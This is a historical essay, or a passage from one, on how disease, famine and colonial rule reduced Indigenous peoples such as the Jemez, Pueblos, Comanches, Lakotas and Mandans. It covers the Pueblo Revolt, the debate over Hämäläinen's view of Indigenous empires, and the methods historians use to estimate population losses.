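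The number of towns fell faster. The geographer Elinore Barrett counted 81 pueblos in 1600 and 31 by 1680, according to a summary of her work by the bookseller SlugBooks, and the Rio Grande valley lost half of its pueblos in the 1630s alone. Carla Sinopoli's *Colonization and the Spread of Disease in the Rio Grande Drainage* gives similar figures of 75 to 90 towns in the sixteenth century and 43 in 1643. Counting towns exaggerates the deaths, though, because the survivors of a small town often moved into a larger one.

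The best local evidence comes from the Jemez Mountains, west of the Rio Grande. A team led by the archaeologist Matthew Liebmann mapped 18 ruined villages there from the air with lasers. According to Scienceline's *Reading human history from the land* (2016), the team used the volume of rubble to work out the buildings' floor space, and then how many people they could hold. Assuming the villages were 50 to 80 per cent full, they had 5,000 to 8,000 inhabitants before the Spaniards came. A friar who worked there between 1621 and 1626 reported 6,566, which is within that range.

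Sinopoli gives the later Spanish counts. The yearly rates below assume that the friar made his count halfway through his stay.

| Date | Jemez people counted | Average loss per year since the last count |
|---|---|---|
| 1621–26 | 6,566 | |
| 1630 | 3,000 | 11% |
| 1644 | 1,860 | 3% |
| 1681 | under 900 | 2% |

The Jemez population fell by about 87 per cent overall. In Harvard Gazette's *New World devastation* (2016), Liebmann attributed the fall largely to disease and pointed out that it began only after 1620, when the missions arrived, some eighty years after first contact. But the steepest decline came before 1630, and the two great epidemics in the Franciscan records struck later, in 1636 and 1640. Alonso de Benavides, who had run the missions, told the king in 1630 that hunger and war had killed more than half of the Jemez.

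Some of the missing people may have been elsewhere. Benavides found the Jemez "scattered all about this kingdom", and his 3,000 were people the friars had newly gathered. The archaeologist Ann Ramenofsky accepts that the population fell in the seventeenth century but distrusts the exact numbers, because Pueblo people repeatedly left their villages and came back. Swetnam, Farella and colleagues (2016), in *Multiscale perspectives of fire, climate and humans in western North America*, keep their estimate at 5,000 to 8,000 until about 1640, which is hard to reconcile with the missionaries' counts. Trees began growing over the ruins between 1630 and 1650, so the villages did empty at about that time, but tree rings cannot show whether families died or moved to missions.

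Other towns lost a smaller share of their people. Pecos, on the eastern edge of the Pueblo country, fell from just under 2,000 people in 1622 to 1,189 in about 1641, according to figures collected by the National Park Service. That is a loss of 40 per cent, while the Jemez lost over 70 per cent in roughly the same period.

Simmons puts the catastrophic decline later and blames the revolt, in which he says the Pueblos lost 5,000 people to battle and flight. By his own estimate for 1598, however, they must have lost several times that number before 1680, so most of the depopulation happened before the revolt.

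### The knotted cords

Drought began in 1666, and famine followed through the 1670s. Apache raids became more frequent, and neither the Spaniards nor their Pueblo allies could stop them. The colony took food and labour from the Pueblos but was now failing to protect them.

The friars had also been attacking Pueblo religion. In the 1650s and 1660s they banned ceremonies, burned masks and raided kivas, the underground rooms where people worshipped. In 1675 the governor arrested 47 religious leaders for sorcery and hanged three. A fourth killed himself. A large Pueblo party went to Santa Fe, the capital, and demanded the release of the rest. Many of the governor's soldiers were away fighting Apaches, so he gave in. One of the men he freed was Po'pay, from the town of Ohkay Owingeh.

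Po'pay moved to Taos, the northernmost pueblo, and spent the next five years planning a revolt. He had no authority over any other town. Pedro Naranjo, an elderly Pueblo ritual expert, explained to Spanish questioners in 1681 that earlier plots had failed for lack of such authority. In his testimony, translated on Empire and American Religion as *Declaration of Pedro Naranjo* (2026), he recalls that conspirators once sent two painted deerskins from town to town as a call to rebel. The Hopis refused them, and the plan collapsed.

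This time runners carried a cord of maguey fibre with one knot for each day left before the uprising, so every town could learn the date without a written message that a Spaniard might read. A town that agreed to join untied a knot and sent up smoke to let the organisers know. According to Naranjo, the leaders also threatened to kill anyone who refused or gave away the secret.

Naranjo had good reason to stress the threats, because he was a prisoner who wanted a pardon and fear was a better excuse than conviction. But he also said that people had "always desired" to live as they had before, and he described their pleasure when the Spaniards left. The threats and the desire could both have been real. Towns with a common grievance might still hesitate to be the first to rebel, and the threats made it more dangerous to wait.

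The plan leaked anyway. On 9 August 1680 the Spaniards captured two young runners from Tesuque and tortured them to learn what the cord meant. Po'pay brought the revolt forward a day, and most of the towns attacked on 10 August. The Hopis were too far away to hear of the change and kept to the original date.

Pueblo fighters first took the Spaniards' horses and closed the roads to Santa Fe. They killed about 400 people, including 21 of the province's 33 priests. By 13 August they had destroyed almost every Spanish settlement outside Santa Fe and surrounded the capital, where they cut off the water. Governor Antonio de Otermín fought his way out on 21 August and led the survivors south to El Paso. Almost 2,000 people left the province, including about 500 Indigenous servants and slaves.

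The colony was small enough for this to work. It had about 2,400 people, including servants, and could arm only about 170 men, while the rebel towns had at least 2,000 men who could fight with bows. Even after eighty years of depopulation, the Pueblos far outnumbered the colonists, whose nearest help was hundreds of kilometres away.

### Twelve years without Spain

Po'pay travelled through the towns and ordered people to burn crosses and images of saints. They were to wash off their baptisms in the rivers with amole, a soapy root, and to leave the wives they had married in church. He told them to plant larger fields, since they no longer had to work for priests and colonists, and he promised them good harvests and health.

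The harvests did not come, the drought continued, and Apaches and Navajos kept raiding. Many people did not want to give up wheat or livestock just because the Spanish had brought them. Naranjo says that Po'pay killed Christians who resisted him. The towns removed Po'pay as leader after about a year and went back to governing themselves.

The Pueblos could still unite against an invasion. Otermín returned in late 1681 with 146 Spaniards and about as many Indigenous soldiers. He took Isleta, a southern town that had not joined the revolt, but withdrew at the start of January when he learned that a large force was gathering against him. Naranjo had warned his questioners that the rebels meant to follow the Spaniards at night and drive off their horses.

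By 1692 the alliance had broken up. Diego de Vargas reached Santa Fe that September with sixty Spanish soldiers and a hundred Indigenous auxiliaries and offered a pardon, and the Pueblos there submitted peacefully. Several towns had already sent men to El Paso to negotiate, probably because they wanted help against other enemies. When Vargas came back with settlers in December 1693, the Pueblos living in Santa Fe refused to let him in. He took the town by force, executed 70 men and gave about 400 women and children to the colonists as slaves. Fourteen pueblos rebelled again in 1696, and he defeated them.

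The Pueblos stayed independent for twelve years, much less time than the Itzá or the Mapuche, but they changed how Spain ruled them. The Spaniards abandoned the encomienda in New Mexico and, as Smithsonian magazine notes, became more tolerant of Pueblo customs. Many feast days now combine a priest's blessing with a Pueblo dance. The Hopis, the most remote of the rebels, never came back under Spanish rule.

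This is strong evidence that depopulation does not have to mean permanent defeat. Spain had won its battles here and had effective control: it collected tribute and ran missions and courts. It lost all three within two weeks to a population that had been shrinking for most of the century.

### The Comanches and the politics of grass

The Comanches, relatives of the Shoshones, moved out of the mountains onto the southern Plains around 1700. Horses had begun to spread north from New Mexico before the revolt, and the herds that the fleeing colonists left behind probably added more. By the mid-eighteenth century, Comanche riders had pushed most of the Apaches off the grasslands between the Arkansas River and central Texas.

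Pekka Hämäläinen calls their method a "politics of grass", a phrase David Waldstreicher explains in *Rethinking the European Conquest of Native Americans*. The Plains grew enormous quantities of grass, which people cannot eat but horses and bison can. Mounted hunters could kill far more bison than hunters on foot. They traded the meat and hides for things the Plains did not provide, such as guns and preserved food, and bred or stole more horses to sell. Larger herds needed more herders, and captives did some of that work.

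Comanches brought hides, horses and captives to trade fairs at Taos and Pecos in New Mexico and left with maize and metal tools. At other times they raided the same province for horses and people. Each band made its own decisions, so one might be trading at Taos while another attacked Pecos, and the governor had nobody to hold responsible. The Comanches also got guns from French traders further east through their farming allies, the Wichitas, so Spain could not easily disarm them by closing its own markets.

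Comanche families adopted some captives and kept or sold others as slaves. Adoption must have replaced some of the dead, but raiders also died on their expeditions. The historian Joaquín Rivaya-Martínez has linked raiding and captive taking to the fall in Comanche numbers, so taking captives probably did less to sustain the Comanche population than adoption did for the Haudenosaunee in the 1650s.

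### Smallpox and the treaties with Spain

Smallpox reached the Comanches in 1780 or 1781. Hämäläinen estimates that they numbered about 40,000 before the epidemic and 20,000 to 30,000 in the early nineteenth century. Pedro Vial and Francisco Xavier Chaves, envoys from Spanish Texas, visited the eastern Comanches in 1785 and reported that the disease had killed two-thirds of them. If half of the 40,000 lived in the east and the western bands lost few people, about 27,000 would have survived, which is within Hämäläinen's range.

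No census supports the figure of 40,000, and a smaller starting population would mean fewer deaths. Still, both the envoys' report and the modern estimates indicate that the epidemic was a disaster for the Comanches. It also killed thousands of people in New Mexico, most of them Pueblos, so the Comanches' neighbours could not easily take advantage of their losses.

The Comanches were also losing battles. In 1779, before the smallpox, Governor Juan Bautista de Anza of New Mexico had surprised and killed Cuerno Verde, their best-known war leader. Smallpox and defeat both gave the Comanches good reason to seek peace in the 1780s. Spain wanted peace too, because it lacked the resources to fight them and the Apaches at once.

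The eastern Comanches made a treaty with Texas in 1785. The western bands chose the chief Ecueracapa to negotiate with Anza, who made peace with them in February 1786. Comanches could visit New Mexico safely and trade at Pecos, and Spain promised presents to their leaders. In return, the Comanches agreed to stop raiding and join Spanish campaigns against the Apaches. They kept their land, paid no tribute and took in no missionaries.

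Although the Comanches had just lost perhaps a third of their people, they obtained by treaty much of what they had been raiding for. Spain's presents to them resembled the stipends it was paying Mapuche leaders in Chile. The treaties also placed some limits on the Comanches, and Anza insisted on dealing with a single chief, which the bands were not used to. The peace in New Mexico largely held until Spanish rule ended in 1821.

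Independent Mexico could seldom pay for presents, and in the 1830s and 1840s Comanche war parties rode hundreds of kilometres south of the Rio Grande for livestock and captives. Hämäläinen writes in *Colonial America Is a Myth* that they turned much of the Mexican Republic into "an extractive hinterland". That fairly describes the damage in parts of northern Mexico, but the Comanches did not govern the towns they raided, so they did not have the kind of effective control that Spain had sought in New Mexico.

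### The Lakotas and the villages on the Missouri

The Lakotas began the eighteenth century in a weak position. They lived in the western Great Lakes country, between the forest and the prairie, where their Cree, Assiniboine and Ojibwe enemies had more guns and better access to French traders. They moved west because these enemies pushed them, beaver became scarce, and bison herds on the prairies attracted them, as Juliette Tran explains in *Phantom Empire* (2021), a review of Hämäläinen's *Lakota America*.

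The Arikaras, Mandans and Hidatsas already lived along the Missouri River in villages of large earth-covered lodges, where they grew maize in the fertile soil and traded it to visitors from all over the northern Plains. Before 1781 they were too strong for the Lakotas to displace.

Smallpox changed this. A passage quoted in Far Outliers' *Smallpox Epidemics of 1775, 1779* (2023) describes an outbreak that began at Quebec in late 1775 and spread down the Atlantic coast with the armies of the American Revolution. But mounted Indians probably carried the disease to the northern Plains from the south in 1781. According to Tran, the Lakotas suffered severely, but less than the river villages did.

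The way people lived explains much of the difference. An earth lodge could hold ten or more people, and a village packed dozens of lodges inside a defensive wall. Once one person fell ill, almost everyone was exposed. The villagers could not easily leave, because their fields and stored maize were there and enemies were outside. The visitors who made them rich could also bring the disease. A Lakota camp was smaller and could split up, so an infection might die out in one group before it reached the next. Horses did not guarantee safety, since riders had brought the smallpox north.

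The French-speaking trader Jean-Baptiste Truteau, who stayed with the Arikaras in 1795, heard that they had once had 32 large villages. Smallpox had struck three times, and only two villages remained. The original number may have been exaggerated, but archaeologists have found the ruins of many villages along that part of the Missouri. War with the Sioux had also destroyed some of the villages.

The Lakotas made the losses worse. During the harsh winters of the 1780s, the different peoples fought over food, and the Lakotas pushed the weakened Arikaras and Mandans north. The Lakotas settled first on the eastern bank of the Missouri and then on the western. They also raided the Pawnees and Omahas further south for pasture and water. Reviews in History's *Lakota America* calls the Lakotas "beneficiaries of catastrophe", a phrase the historian John Murrin coined for English colonists.

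The valley gave the Lakotas shelter, timber and winter grass for their horses. It also put them between two trading systems. They exchanged furs for British goods through their Dakota relatives in the east, and they forced merchants coming upriver from St Louis to pay for passage. In the early nineteenth century they expanded again towards the Black Hills. American companies bought their bison robes and opened trading posts farther west as they moved. By the late 1860s the average Lakota family owned more than twenty horses, according to Kirk Center's *Lakota America*.

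### The vaccinations of 1832 and the epidemic of 1837

In May 1832 the United States Congress voted $12,000 to vaccinate Indigenous people against smallpox. Doctors travelled up the Missouri that summer and vaccinated some of the Sioux, including Lakotas, but did not reach the Mandans. Lewis Cass, the secretary of war, had written that no surgeon should go beyond the Mandans under any circumstances, and preferably not beyond the Arikaras.

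Cass may have been trying to limit the expense and danger of a long journey, but the historian J. Diane Pearson has argued that his department favoured nations that were useful to the United States, as trading partners or as people it wanted to move. The Arikaras had fought American traders and soldiers in 1823, which may have counted against them. The protection Congress had paid for stopped just short of the most vulnerable villages on the river.

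Five years later, in June 1837, an American Fur Company steamboat came up the Missouri with smallpox on board, and the company unloaded its goods at Fort Clark, next to the Mandan villages. Within a few months, the Mandans fell from about 1,600 people to fewer than 150. A loss of over 90 per cent was rare in a single outbreak. The Arikaras and Hidatsas lost perhaps half of their people. The Arikaras may have done better than the Mandans because they had older members who were immune from earlier outbreaks.

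Smallpox killed Lakotas in 1837 too, but many of them were away from the river. Vaccination probably saved some, though the doctors had treated too few people to protect the whole nation. The contrast with the Mandans is therefore due more to where the Lakotas were living than to the act of Congress. Even so, the campaign widened an advantage the Lakotas already had, because it protected some of them and left their rivals exposed.

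The surviving Hidatsas and Mandans built Like-a-Fishhook Village together in 1845, and the Arikaras joined them in 1862, largely for protection against the Lakotas. The same kind of coalescence had preserved the Catawbas. It kept the three peoples alive but could not restore their place on the river, which no colonial army had taken from them. For most of the period, the Lakotas gained the most from disease on the northern Plains.

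### Hämäläinen's empires

Hämäläinen, a historian at Oxford, centres a new account of North American history on these two cases. He argues that by 1776 European powers claimed nearly all of the continent, but Indigenous peoples still controlled it. Textbook maps that colour the interior as Spanish or British show claims that nobody could enforce. He thinks it is more accurate to speak of "an Indigenous America that was only slowly and unevenly becoming colonial".

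He argues that Indigenous nations survived and that the Comanches and Lakotas also built their own empires, partly to survive colonialism. Kinship let them recruit fighters from several nations and form alliances that set the colonial powers against each other. He sees the Lakota victories over the United States in the 1860s and 1876 as the result of a long history of power, while older histories treated them as flukes.

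Some reviewers have adopted his language. One, in The New York Review of Books, calls the Lakota leader Red Cloud one of the heads of a "vibrant, violent, and relatively young Indian empire". Tran finds the case for the label "empire" quite convincing in places. The Lakotas expanded, made others depend on them, collected tolls and enforced boundaries, even though they had no emperor, tax office or permanent army.

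But she also sees a problem with calling the Lakotas an empire, because they depended on a rival for guns and income. Their wealth came from selling furs and robes to Europeans and Americans, and in the later nineteenth century they relied heavily on payments from the United States government. She adds that a word describes each society less precisely when it covers more kinds of society.

Waldstreicher complains that Hämäläinen never defines "empire". He allows that the Comanches and Lakotas may qualify if an empire is an expanding and somewhat centralised state that exploits others, but he thinks historians should then judge them as they would judge Spain or Britain. In his view, Hämäläinen praises Indigenous powers for the same exploitation and trickery he condemns in Europeans, and presents slavery among them as adoption when much of it had become a trade.

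Indigenous scholars have made a different objection. In a passage Waldstreicher quotes, the Lakota historian Nick Estes accuses Hämäläinen of "moral relativist" work that feeds "white settler fantasies". The historian Jameson Sweet has also criticized the book on the Lakotas. Their concern is partly political, because Americans long used stories of warlike, roaming Indians to justify taking Indigenous land, and calling the Lakotas an empire can make the wars of the 1870s look like a contest between two equally guilty conquerors. In the ZNetwork interview *America's Origin Story Is a Myth*, Estes says that for most of US history, official policy was to settle enough white people to secure the dispossession of Indigenous people, and the Lakotas had no comparable policy towards the Americans.

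Estes also rejects disease as the main explanation of conquest. In *The Empire of All Maladies*, an essay extract published by Bunk, he calls that explanation a myth that blames chance for deaths that invaders caused by war and theft. The Jemez evidence partly supports him, since hunger and war had done great damage there before the first recorded epidemics. The Mandan case fits his argument less well, because smallpox killed almost all of them within months, when no invader was making war on them or taking their labour, although the fur company brought the disease and Cass had kept the vaccine from them.

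### What the argument keeps without the label

The Comanches in 1786 and the Lakotas in 1840 were independent, whether or not Hämäläinen is right to call them empires. Spanish officials paid for peace, merchants paid to pass through, and no colonial court or tax collector operated in Comanche or Lakota country.

His point about maps also holds. It is easier to defend without the label, because it then applies to the Pueblos between 1680 and 1692 and to the Hopis afterwards, who kept Spain out of their towns but did not rule anyone else.

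Hämäläinen is less convincing in his broader claims that the Lakotas protected scores of smaller nations from American expansion and were "the leading guardians of the Indigenous continent". Reviews in History points out that the Pawnees and Crows scouted and fought for the United States in the 1870s because they considered the Lakotas the greater danger. The Arikaras also provided scouts for the army. Some weaker peoples, such as the Cheyennes and Poncas, gained protection by joining the Lakotas or adopting their way of life, but the Lakotas were likely to make war on those whose land they wanted.

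He also places the peak of Indigenous power in North America in the mid-to-late nineteenth century. That is true only of the Plains. By 1840 the United States had expelled most of the large nations east of the Mississippi, and the Mandans had almost disappeared. Two strong nations in the west did not outweigh those losses, and one of them had grown partly at the expense of people who had died.

Not everyone within a strong nation shared in its success. Lakota men gained standing through hunting and war, while many women, especially captives and younger wives, spent their days preparing hides for sale. Intensive hunting for the hide trade, drought, and the migrants' livestock badly reduced the bison of the Missouri valley between 1830 and 1860. The Lakotas then had to push further west into Crow country to find enough animals. This gained them territory but gave the Crows another reason to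 help the American army.

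## Did the peoples who held out lose fewer lives to disease?

Smallpox helped the Lakotas because it killed a smaller share of them than of the villagers along the Missouri. If the Itzá, Mapuche, Haudenosaunee and Comanches also lost relatively few people to disease, their remaining numbers would largely explain their long resistance, and the expectation that mass death brings quick conquest could still be right. Checking this requires estimates of the losses of each of these peoples and of peoples whom Europeans conquered quickly.

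### How historians estimate losses

Historians of Spanish America usually base population estimates on tribute lists, which recorded the people who owed goods or labour to the Crown or a colonist. They multiply the number of tribute payers by an assumed household size. *The Demographic Collapse of Native Peoples of the Americas, 1492-1650* (Newson, 1993) explains that Woodrow Borah and Sherburne Cook relied heavily on such records to estimate that central Mexico had 25.2 million people before the conquest. The lists cover only people whom officials could find. In Ecuador the Indigenous population seems to have grown from the 1590s, but scholars disagree about whether the growth was real. Officials may have become better at registering people, or migrants may have arrived.

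Parish registers give more detail about particular places. Newson points out in an earlier article, *Indian Population Patterns in Colonial Spanish America*, that research has tended to stay local because the registers are so abundant.

Historians have less written evidence for the peoples who held out than for those who were conquered, because independent peoples were not counted for tribute and few of their dead were entered in church burial registers. Historians depend instead on visitors who counted houses or warriors, or who repeated what survivors told them.

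An accurate population count is misleading if a writer gives it the wrong year. Archaeology's *What Happened After 1492?* (2016) says the Jemez population of New Mexico fell by almost 90 per cent between 1620 and 1640, but Spanish counts put the loss at only about 72 per cent in 1644.

House counts depend on good dating. Archaeologists long dated villages in north-eastern North America mainly by the European goods in them. Manning, Lorentzen and Hart (2021), in *Resolving Indigenous village occupations and social history across the long century*, instead used radiocarbon to build an independent chronology for three well-known Mohawk villages.

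Researchers also use large sets of radiocarbon dates to track past populations, reasoning that more people leave more charcoal and food waste to date. Robinson, Bocinsky and colleagues (2020), in *Dendrochronological dates confirm a Late Prehistoric population decline in the American Southwest*, warn that such series can be biased, so they checked one against tree rings. The radiocarbon dates suggest widespread population collapses in and beyond the Southwest between 1300 and 1600. The continental study of 2025 that found a peak around 1150 also found a brief recovery around 1500 and a sharp fall when Europeans arrived, according to DRI's *New Study Traces Indigenous Population Shifts in North America Before Europeans*. The baseline therefore matters. A people that had shrunk by 30 per cent before 1500, and then lost 90 per cent of the remainder, was 93 per cent below its peak, but Europeans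 played no part in the first decline.

DNA provides another check. Members of a small population share many recent ancestors, so long stretches of their DNA match. Geneticists use these matches to estimate an "effective population size", the size of an idealised population with the same genetic history. This figure is usually well below the number of living people.

The leaders of Picuris Pueblo, in northern New Mexico, asked for a genomic study. Pinotti, Adler and colleagues (2025), in *Picuris Pueblo oral history and genomics reveal continuity in US Southwest*, sequenced 16 ancient genomes and 13 from living members, and found no sign that the population declined before Europeans came. This need not contradict the regional radiocarbon evidence, since one community's population can hold steady while others empty. The team estimates that the pueblo had about 3,000 people before contact and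 lost at least 85 per cent within several decades. By 1700 only about 300 remained.

The figure of 3,000 comes from archaeology and oral tradition. The DNA evidence is compatible with it but cannot establish it. Pinotti and colleagues' main estimates of effective population size run from 3,190 to 5,480, and they cite ratios of effective size to actual population between 0.21 and 0.65. Dividing the effective sizes by these ratios gives an actual population of about 4,900 to 26,000. Pinotti and colleagues think some 10,000 people may have belonged to a wider Picuris sphere of influence.

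Death tolls are even harder to estimate from broader genetic studies. *The immunogenetic impact of European colonization in the Americas* reviews one study in which the effective number of women fell by about half around 500 years ago, and another that found a bottleneck about 175 years ago. In *Demographic History of Indigenous Populations in Mesoamerica Based on mtDNA Sequence Data*, the modelled decline begins a few hundred years before Europeans came. *Continuity and discontinuity in Native American populations* (2026) describes genetic continuity after contact in some populations and breaks in others. Migration can cause such breaks, as can deaths.

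Repeated head counts would be far better evidence, but they are rare. *Demographic synchrony increases volatility and extinction risk in human populations* (2026) uses 1,580 census estimates, the earliest from 1749, for 227 Indigenous populations in Brazil. All of these populations probably crashed at some point. No comparable set of estimates exists for the Itzá or the Comanches.

### How the starting figure changes the loss

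Newson gives a disputed range of 10 to 25 million people for central Mexico before the conquest, and about 1 million at the lowest point. That is a loss of 90 to 96 per cent, a narrow range given that the starting estimates differ by 15 million people. If the low point was 1.5 million, as Koch and colleagues estimate, the loss was 85 to 94 per cent.

The same method is much less reliable for peoples that lost fewer lives, and the objection depends most on those cases. Suppose 25,000 Comanches were left after the smallpox of 1780–81. If there had been 40,000 before it, as Hämäläinen estimates, they lost about 38 per cent. An earlier population of 30,000 would make the loss 17 per cent, and one of 60,000 would make it 58 per cent. No known count rules out either alternative.

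### Comparing the losses

The table lists the main estimates. Some rows cover one epidemic and others several generations, so the periods matter as much as the percentages.

| People or region | Before | After | Loss | Period | Under colonial rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Itzá, before conquest | No estimate | About 60,000, with refugees | No estimate | 1525–1697 | No |
| Lake Petén Itzá, after conquest | 60,000 | 7,200 | 88% | 1697–1707 | Yes |
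| Mapuche | 570,000–1 million | 150,000 | 74–85% | From 1550; low point undated | Partly, until 1598–1604 |
| Mohawks, first epidemic | 7,740 | 2,835 | 63% | From 1634 | No |
| Mohawks, longer term | 7,740 | Almost 2,000 | About 74% | 1634 to 1670s | No |
| Comanches | 40,000 | 20,000–30,000 | 25–50% | 1780 to early 1800s | No |
| Lakotas | No estimate | No estimate | Less than the river villages | 1781 | No |
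| Mandans | 1,600 | Under 150 | Over 90% | 1837 | No |
| Central Mexico | 10–25 million | 1 million | 90–96% | 1519 to early 1600s | Yes, from 1521 |
| Central Andean highlands | No total given | No total given | 71% | Contact to 1571 | Yes |
| Jemez | 6,566 | Under 900 | About 87% | 1620s to 1681 | Yes, until 1680 |
| Picuris | About 3,000 | About 300 | 90% | Contact to 1700 | Yes, for most of the 1600s |

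The conquered peoples generally lost more to disease, but much of that loss came after their conquest. The Aztec capital fell in 1521, during an epidemic that killed perhaps 30 to 50 per cent of the people of Mexico. On these figures, the Mohawks lost a larger share in their first epidemic, about 63 per cent, yet no colony ruled them.

The Andes provide a sharper test because Spain ruled both the highlands and the coast. Newson's figures imply that the central highlands had lost 71 per cent of their pre-conquest population by 1571, and the nearby coast 98 per cent. Jones (2003), in *Virgin Soils Revisited*, reports that Huamanga, a region of highland Peru, lost only 20 per cent of its people between 1532 and 1570. He credits a high birth rate, remote high-altitude settlements, shrewd politics and luck. Huamanga still came under Spanish rule. The Mapuche lost roughly as large a share as the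 Andean highlanders, or a larger one, but drove Spain out of most of their country.

### One epidemic or a century of them

A people that loses a third of its members in one outbreak can recover within living memory, in about 41 years if it grows by 1 per cent a year. After a fall of 90 per cent, recovery at the same rate would take about 230 years.

Epidemics usually came back before the survivors had replaced the dead. Suppose an outbreak kills a third of the people every twenty years. After five outbreaks in a century, the population is 64 per cent smaller if it grows by 1 per cent a year in between, and 87 per cent smaller if it doesn't grow. The disease is equally deadly in both cases, but the population that grew between outbreaks ends up nearly three times as large.

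Newson therefore thinks historians have paid too much attention to deaths and too little to births. Epidemics killed many women of childbearing age, and the widowed lost fertile years while looking for new partners. In a small community, custom might rule out most of the remaining partners. Hunger and stress could stop menstruation, and early colonial documents describe sexual abstinence, abortion and infanticide. Even a decline of 1 per cent a year, which people living through it might hardly notice, halves a population in seventy years.

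Populations under Spanish rule also recovered at very different times. Mexico's Indigenous population began to rise in the 1620s and 1630s, but Peru's kept falling until the second half of the eighteenth century. The same kinds of disease had reached both countries in the sixteenth century, so how people lived and worked must explain much of this difference of more than a hundred years.

Independent peoples could also adopt captives or take in refugees, though only births added to the Indigenous population as a whole.

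### Disease or conquest?

David Jones objects to the common statement that Indigenous people died because they had "no immunity". Writers who say this may mean that people lacked protective genes, that they had not caught the diseases as children, or that hunger and exhaustion had weakened them. Colonists bear much more responsibility for hunger and exhaustion than for the other two. The evidence that people lacked protective genes is weak. The immunologist Francis Black found that isolated Amazonian peoples responded normally to measles and to several vaccines. Black suggested instead that a virus could adapt to one person's immune system and then do more harm to the next person if the two were genetically similar. Jones considers this plausible but unproven for the historical epidemics.

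Jones relies mostly on comparisons between neighbours. The Navajos increased steadily after Europeans arrived, and fared better than the nearby Hopis because herding was easier to adapt to the pressures of American settlement. In the South Pacific, Hawaiians suffered more than Samoans, which Jones links to differences in how Europeans took land. He also contrasts the Maya of Lamanai, who lived under heavy colonial rule, with those of more isolated Tipu, who had lower mortality. That comparison is weaker, because the Maya largely ran both towns themselves and nobody counted the dead in the first epidemics.

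Several historians put more of the blame on colonists than Jones does. According to American Indian magazine, Andrés Reséndez guesses that a "nexus of slavery, overwork and famine" killed more Indigenous people in the Caribbean before 1550 than smallpox, influenza and malaria did. He points to the slaving expeditions of the 1510s, when colonists were trying to maintain their workforce. Paul Kelton, a historian of the Southeast, has argued that the English trade in Indigenous slaves spread smallpox across that region in the 1690s.

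Kelton also co-edited *Beyond Germs* (Cameron, Kelton and Swedlund 2015), the main collection of work on this side of the debate. The publisher's summary (UBC Press, *Beyond Germs*) lists genocide, forced labour and displacement among the causes of population decline, and presents the book as a challenge to the virgin-soil explanation. The BC Review's *Devastation beyond germs* notes that the chapters by Jones and the anthropologist Clark Spencer Larsen extend their earlier publications, so not all of the book's evidence was new.

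Livi-Bacci (2006), in *The Depopulation of Hispanic America after the Conquest*, reports that conquerors, officials and missionaries who saw the decline blamed excessive work, the seizure of labour, war and social dislocation as well as disease. Many of them wanted to condemn rival colonists or change the law, but they had less reason to agree with one another.

### How much food could the colonists take?

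The Italian demographer Massimo Livi Bacci used a model to examine whether colonists' demands alone could have caused a population collapse. He calls the model speculative in *Las múltiples causas de la catástrofe* (2003), but it shows how the starting population affects the argument about causes.

He supposes that Hispaniola had 150,000 Taínos, its Indigenous people, and 3,000 colonists in 1502. Each colonist uses as much food as three Taínos, so together they need 9,000 rations. The Taínos grow only what they eat, which means 9,000 of them must work to feed the colonists. Another 12,000 mine gold, and 12,000 farmers feed the miners. Livi Bacci adds up the rations of all these people and compares them with what the remaining 117,000 Taínos need:

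(9,000 + 9,000 + 12,000 + 12,000) ÷ 117,000 = 35.9 per cent

He calls a cut of this size unbearable, but the sum seems to count some food twice. It includes both the food the 21,000 farmers grow for others and the food they eat themselves. Everyone else has to replace only what those farmers eat, which is 21,000 rations, or 18 per cent. That is half his figure, but it could still mean famine for people who kept no surplus.

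If Hispaniola had 1.5 million people instead, Livi Bacci's method gives a loss of only 2.9 per cent. The colonists' demands then look trivial, and an epidemic seems the only cause large enough to explain the collapse. A scholar who assumes a high initial population is therefore likely to blame disease, while a lower estimate leaves more room for other causes.

On Hispaniola, the dates favour the low estimates and Reséndez. Livi Bacci assumes that the Taíno population had already fallen by half by 1502, which implies 300,000 people in 1492. The 1508 census counted 60,000, which would be a loss of 80 per cent. The earliest date usually given for smallpox in the Caribbean is 1507, a year before that census. Influenza or another disease may have struck earlier, so the dates do not rule out disease as a cause.

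The model's result for Mexico is different. In 1570 Mexico had about 20,000 Europeans and 3.3 million Indigenous people. Even if the Indigenous population grew no surplus, the colonists and their suppliers would have used less than 4 per cent of what everyone else needed. Livi Bacci concludes that other causes, such as epidemics, must explain the population decline in Mexico and the Andes, although seizures of food and labour could still be disastrous in particular places.

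### Epidemics without a conquest

New infections could kill on a vast scale without a colonial government. Jones himself gives the example of Iceland, where smallpox returned in 1707 after a long absence and killed about 18,000 of the 50,000 inhabitants in a year. That is 36 per cent, within the range for Mexico in 1520, and the victims were Europeans. Iceland had too few people for smallpox to circulate all the time, so most adults had never caught it.

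The Mohawk losses of 1634 also show that independence was little protection against a first epidemic. Dutch traders had brought the Mohawks into regular contact with Europeans, but no colonist taxed them or made them work.

Poor conditions still made an infection worse. Jones notes that almost 40 per cent of Union soldiers who caught smallpox in the American Civil War died, many of them from populations that had known the disease for centuries. The Mandans had been short of food since the winter before the epidemic of 1837, and cold rain kept them in their crowded lodges. This evidence counts against a purely biological explanation, but it does not make the Mandan epidemic a colonial killing, since colonial officials did not cause the rain.

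Colonial rule probably did more damage after the first outbreak, when survivors needed food and time to raise children. Olavarría's report of 1594 implies that the area around Santiago, in Chile, lost at least 93 per cent of its native men. The Mapuche further south lost 74 to 85 per cent, according to the estimates in the table. Both sets of figures are rough, and the Santiago losses would include men who fled, but the higher loss there is consistent with Jones's argument.

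New Mexico provides better evidence on timing, since the Jemez collapse followed the missions rather than first contact. SMU, one researcher's university, points to the daily contact with Spaniards that missions brought. That contact brought infection, violence and forced labour together, so nobody can attribute each death at Jemez to either disease or colonialism. People who kept missions out avoided that combination. The Itzá suffered their worst recorded collapse after Spain took their capital.

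Peoples who lost fewer lives to disease might have found it easier to stay free, but staying free also kept their losses down. Comparing final death tolls mixes these two effects and so overstates how much low mortality helped resistance.

### Did dispersal and mobility protect people?

Small, scattered camps had helped the Lakotas because an epidemic continues only while each sick person infects, on average, at least one other. Jones cites the geographer Jody Decker's finding that a single epidemic on the northern Plains affected neighbouring peoples very differently, depending on their density, food supply, immunity and location, and on the season.

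The Mapuche lived dispersed across their territory, which should have slowed infection when they were not assembled. But each levo, or small tribe, held meetings that brought all its members together. Political meetings can spread disease efficiently, as they did in Fiji in 1875, when measles passed from the royal family to regional and then local leaders through conferences held to explain a treaty with Britain. Mapuche war councils and parlamentos could have done the same, although no source seems to record a case.

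Mobility was a more doubtful advantage. A family that left a village before catching smallpox might escape, but an infected person usually fell ill only after about twelve days, long enough to carry the infection hundreds of kilometres on horseback. The eastern Comanches were highly mobile, yet Spanish envoys heard that smallpox had killed two-thirds of them.

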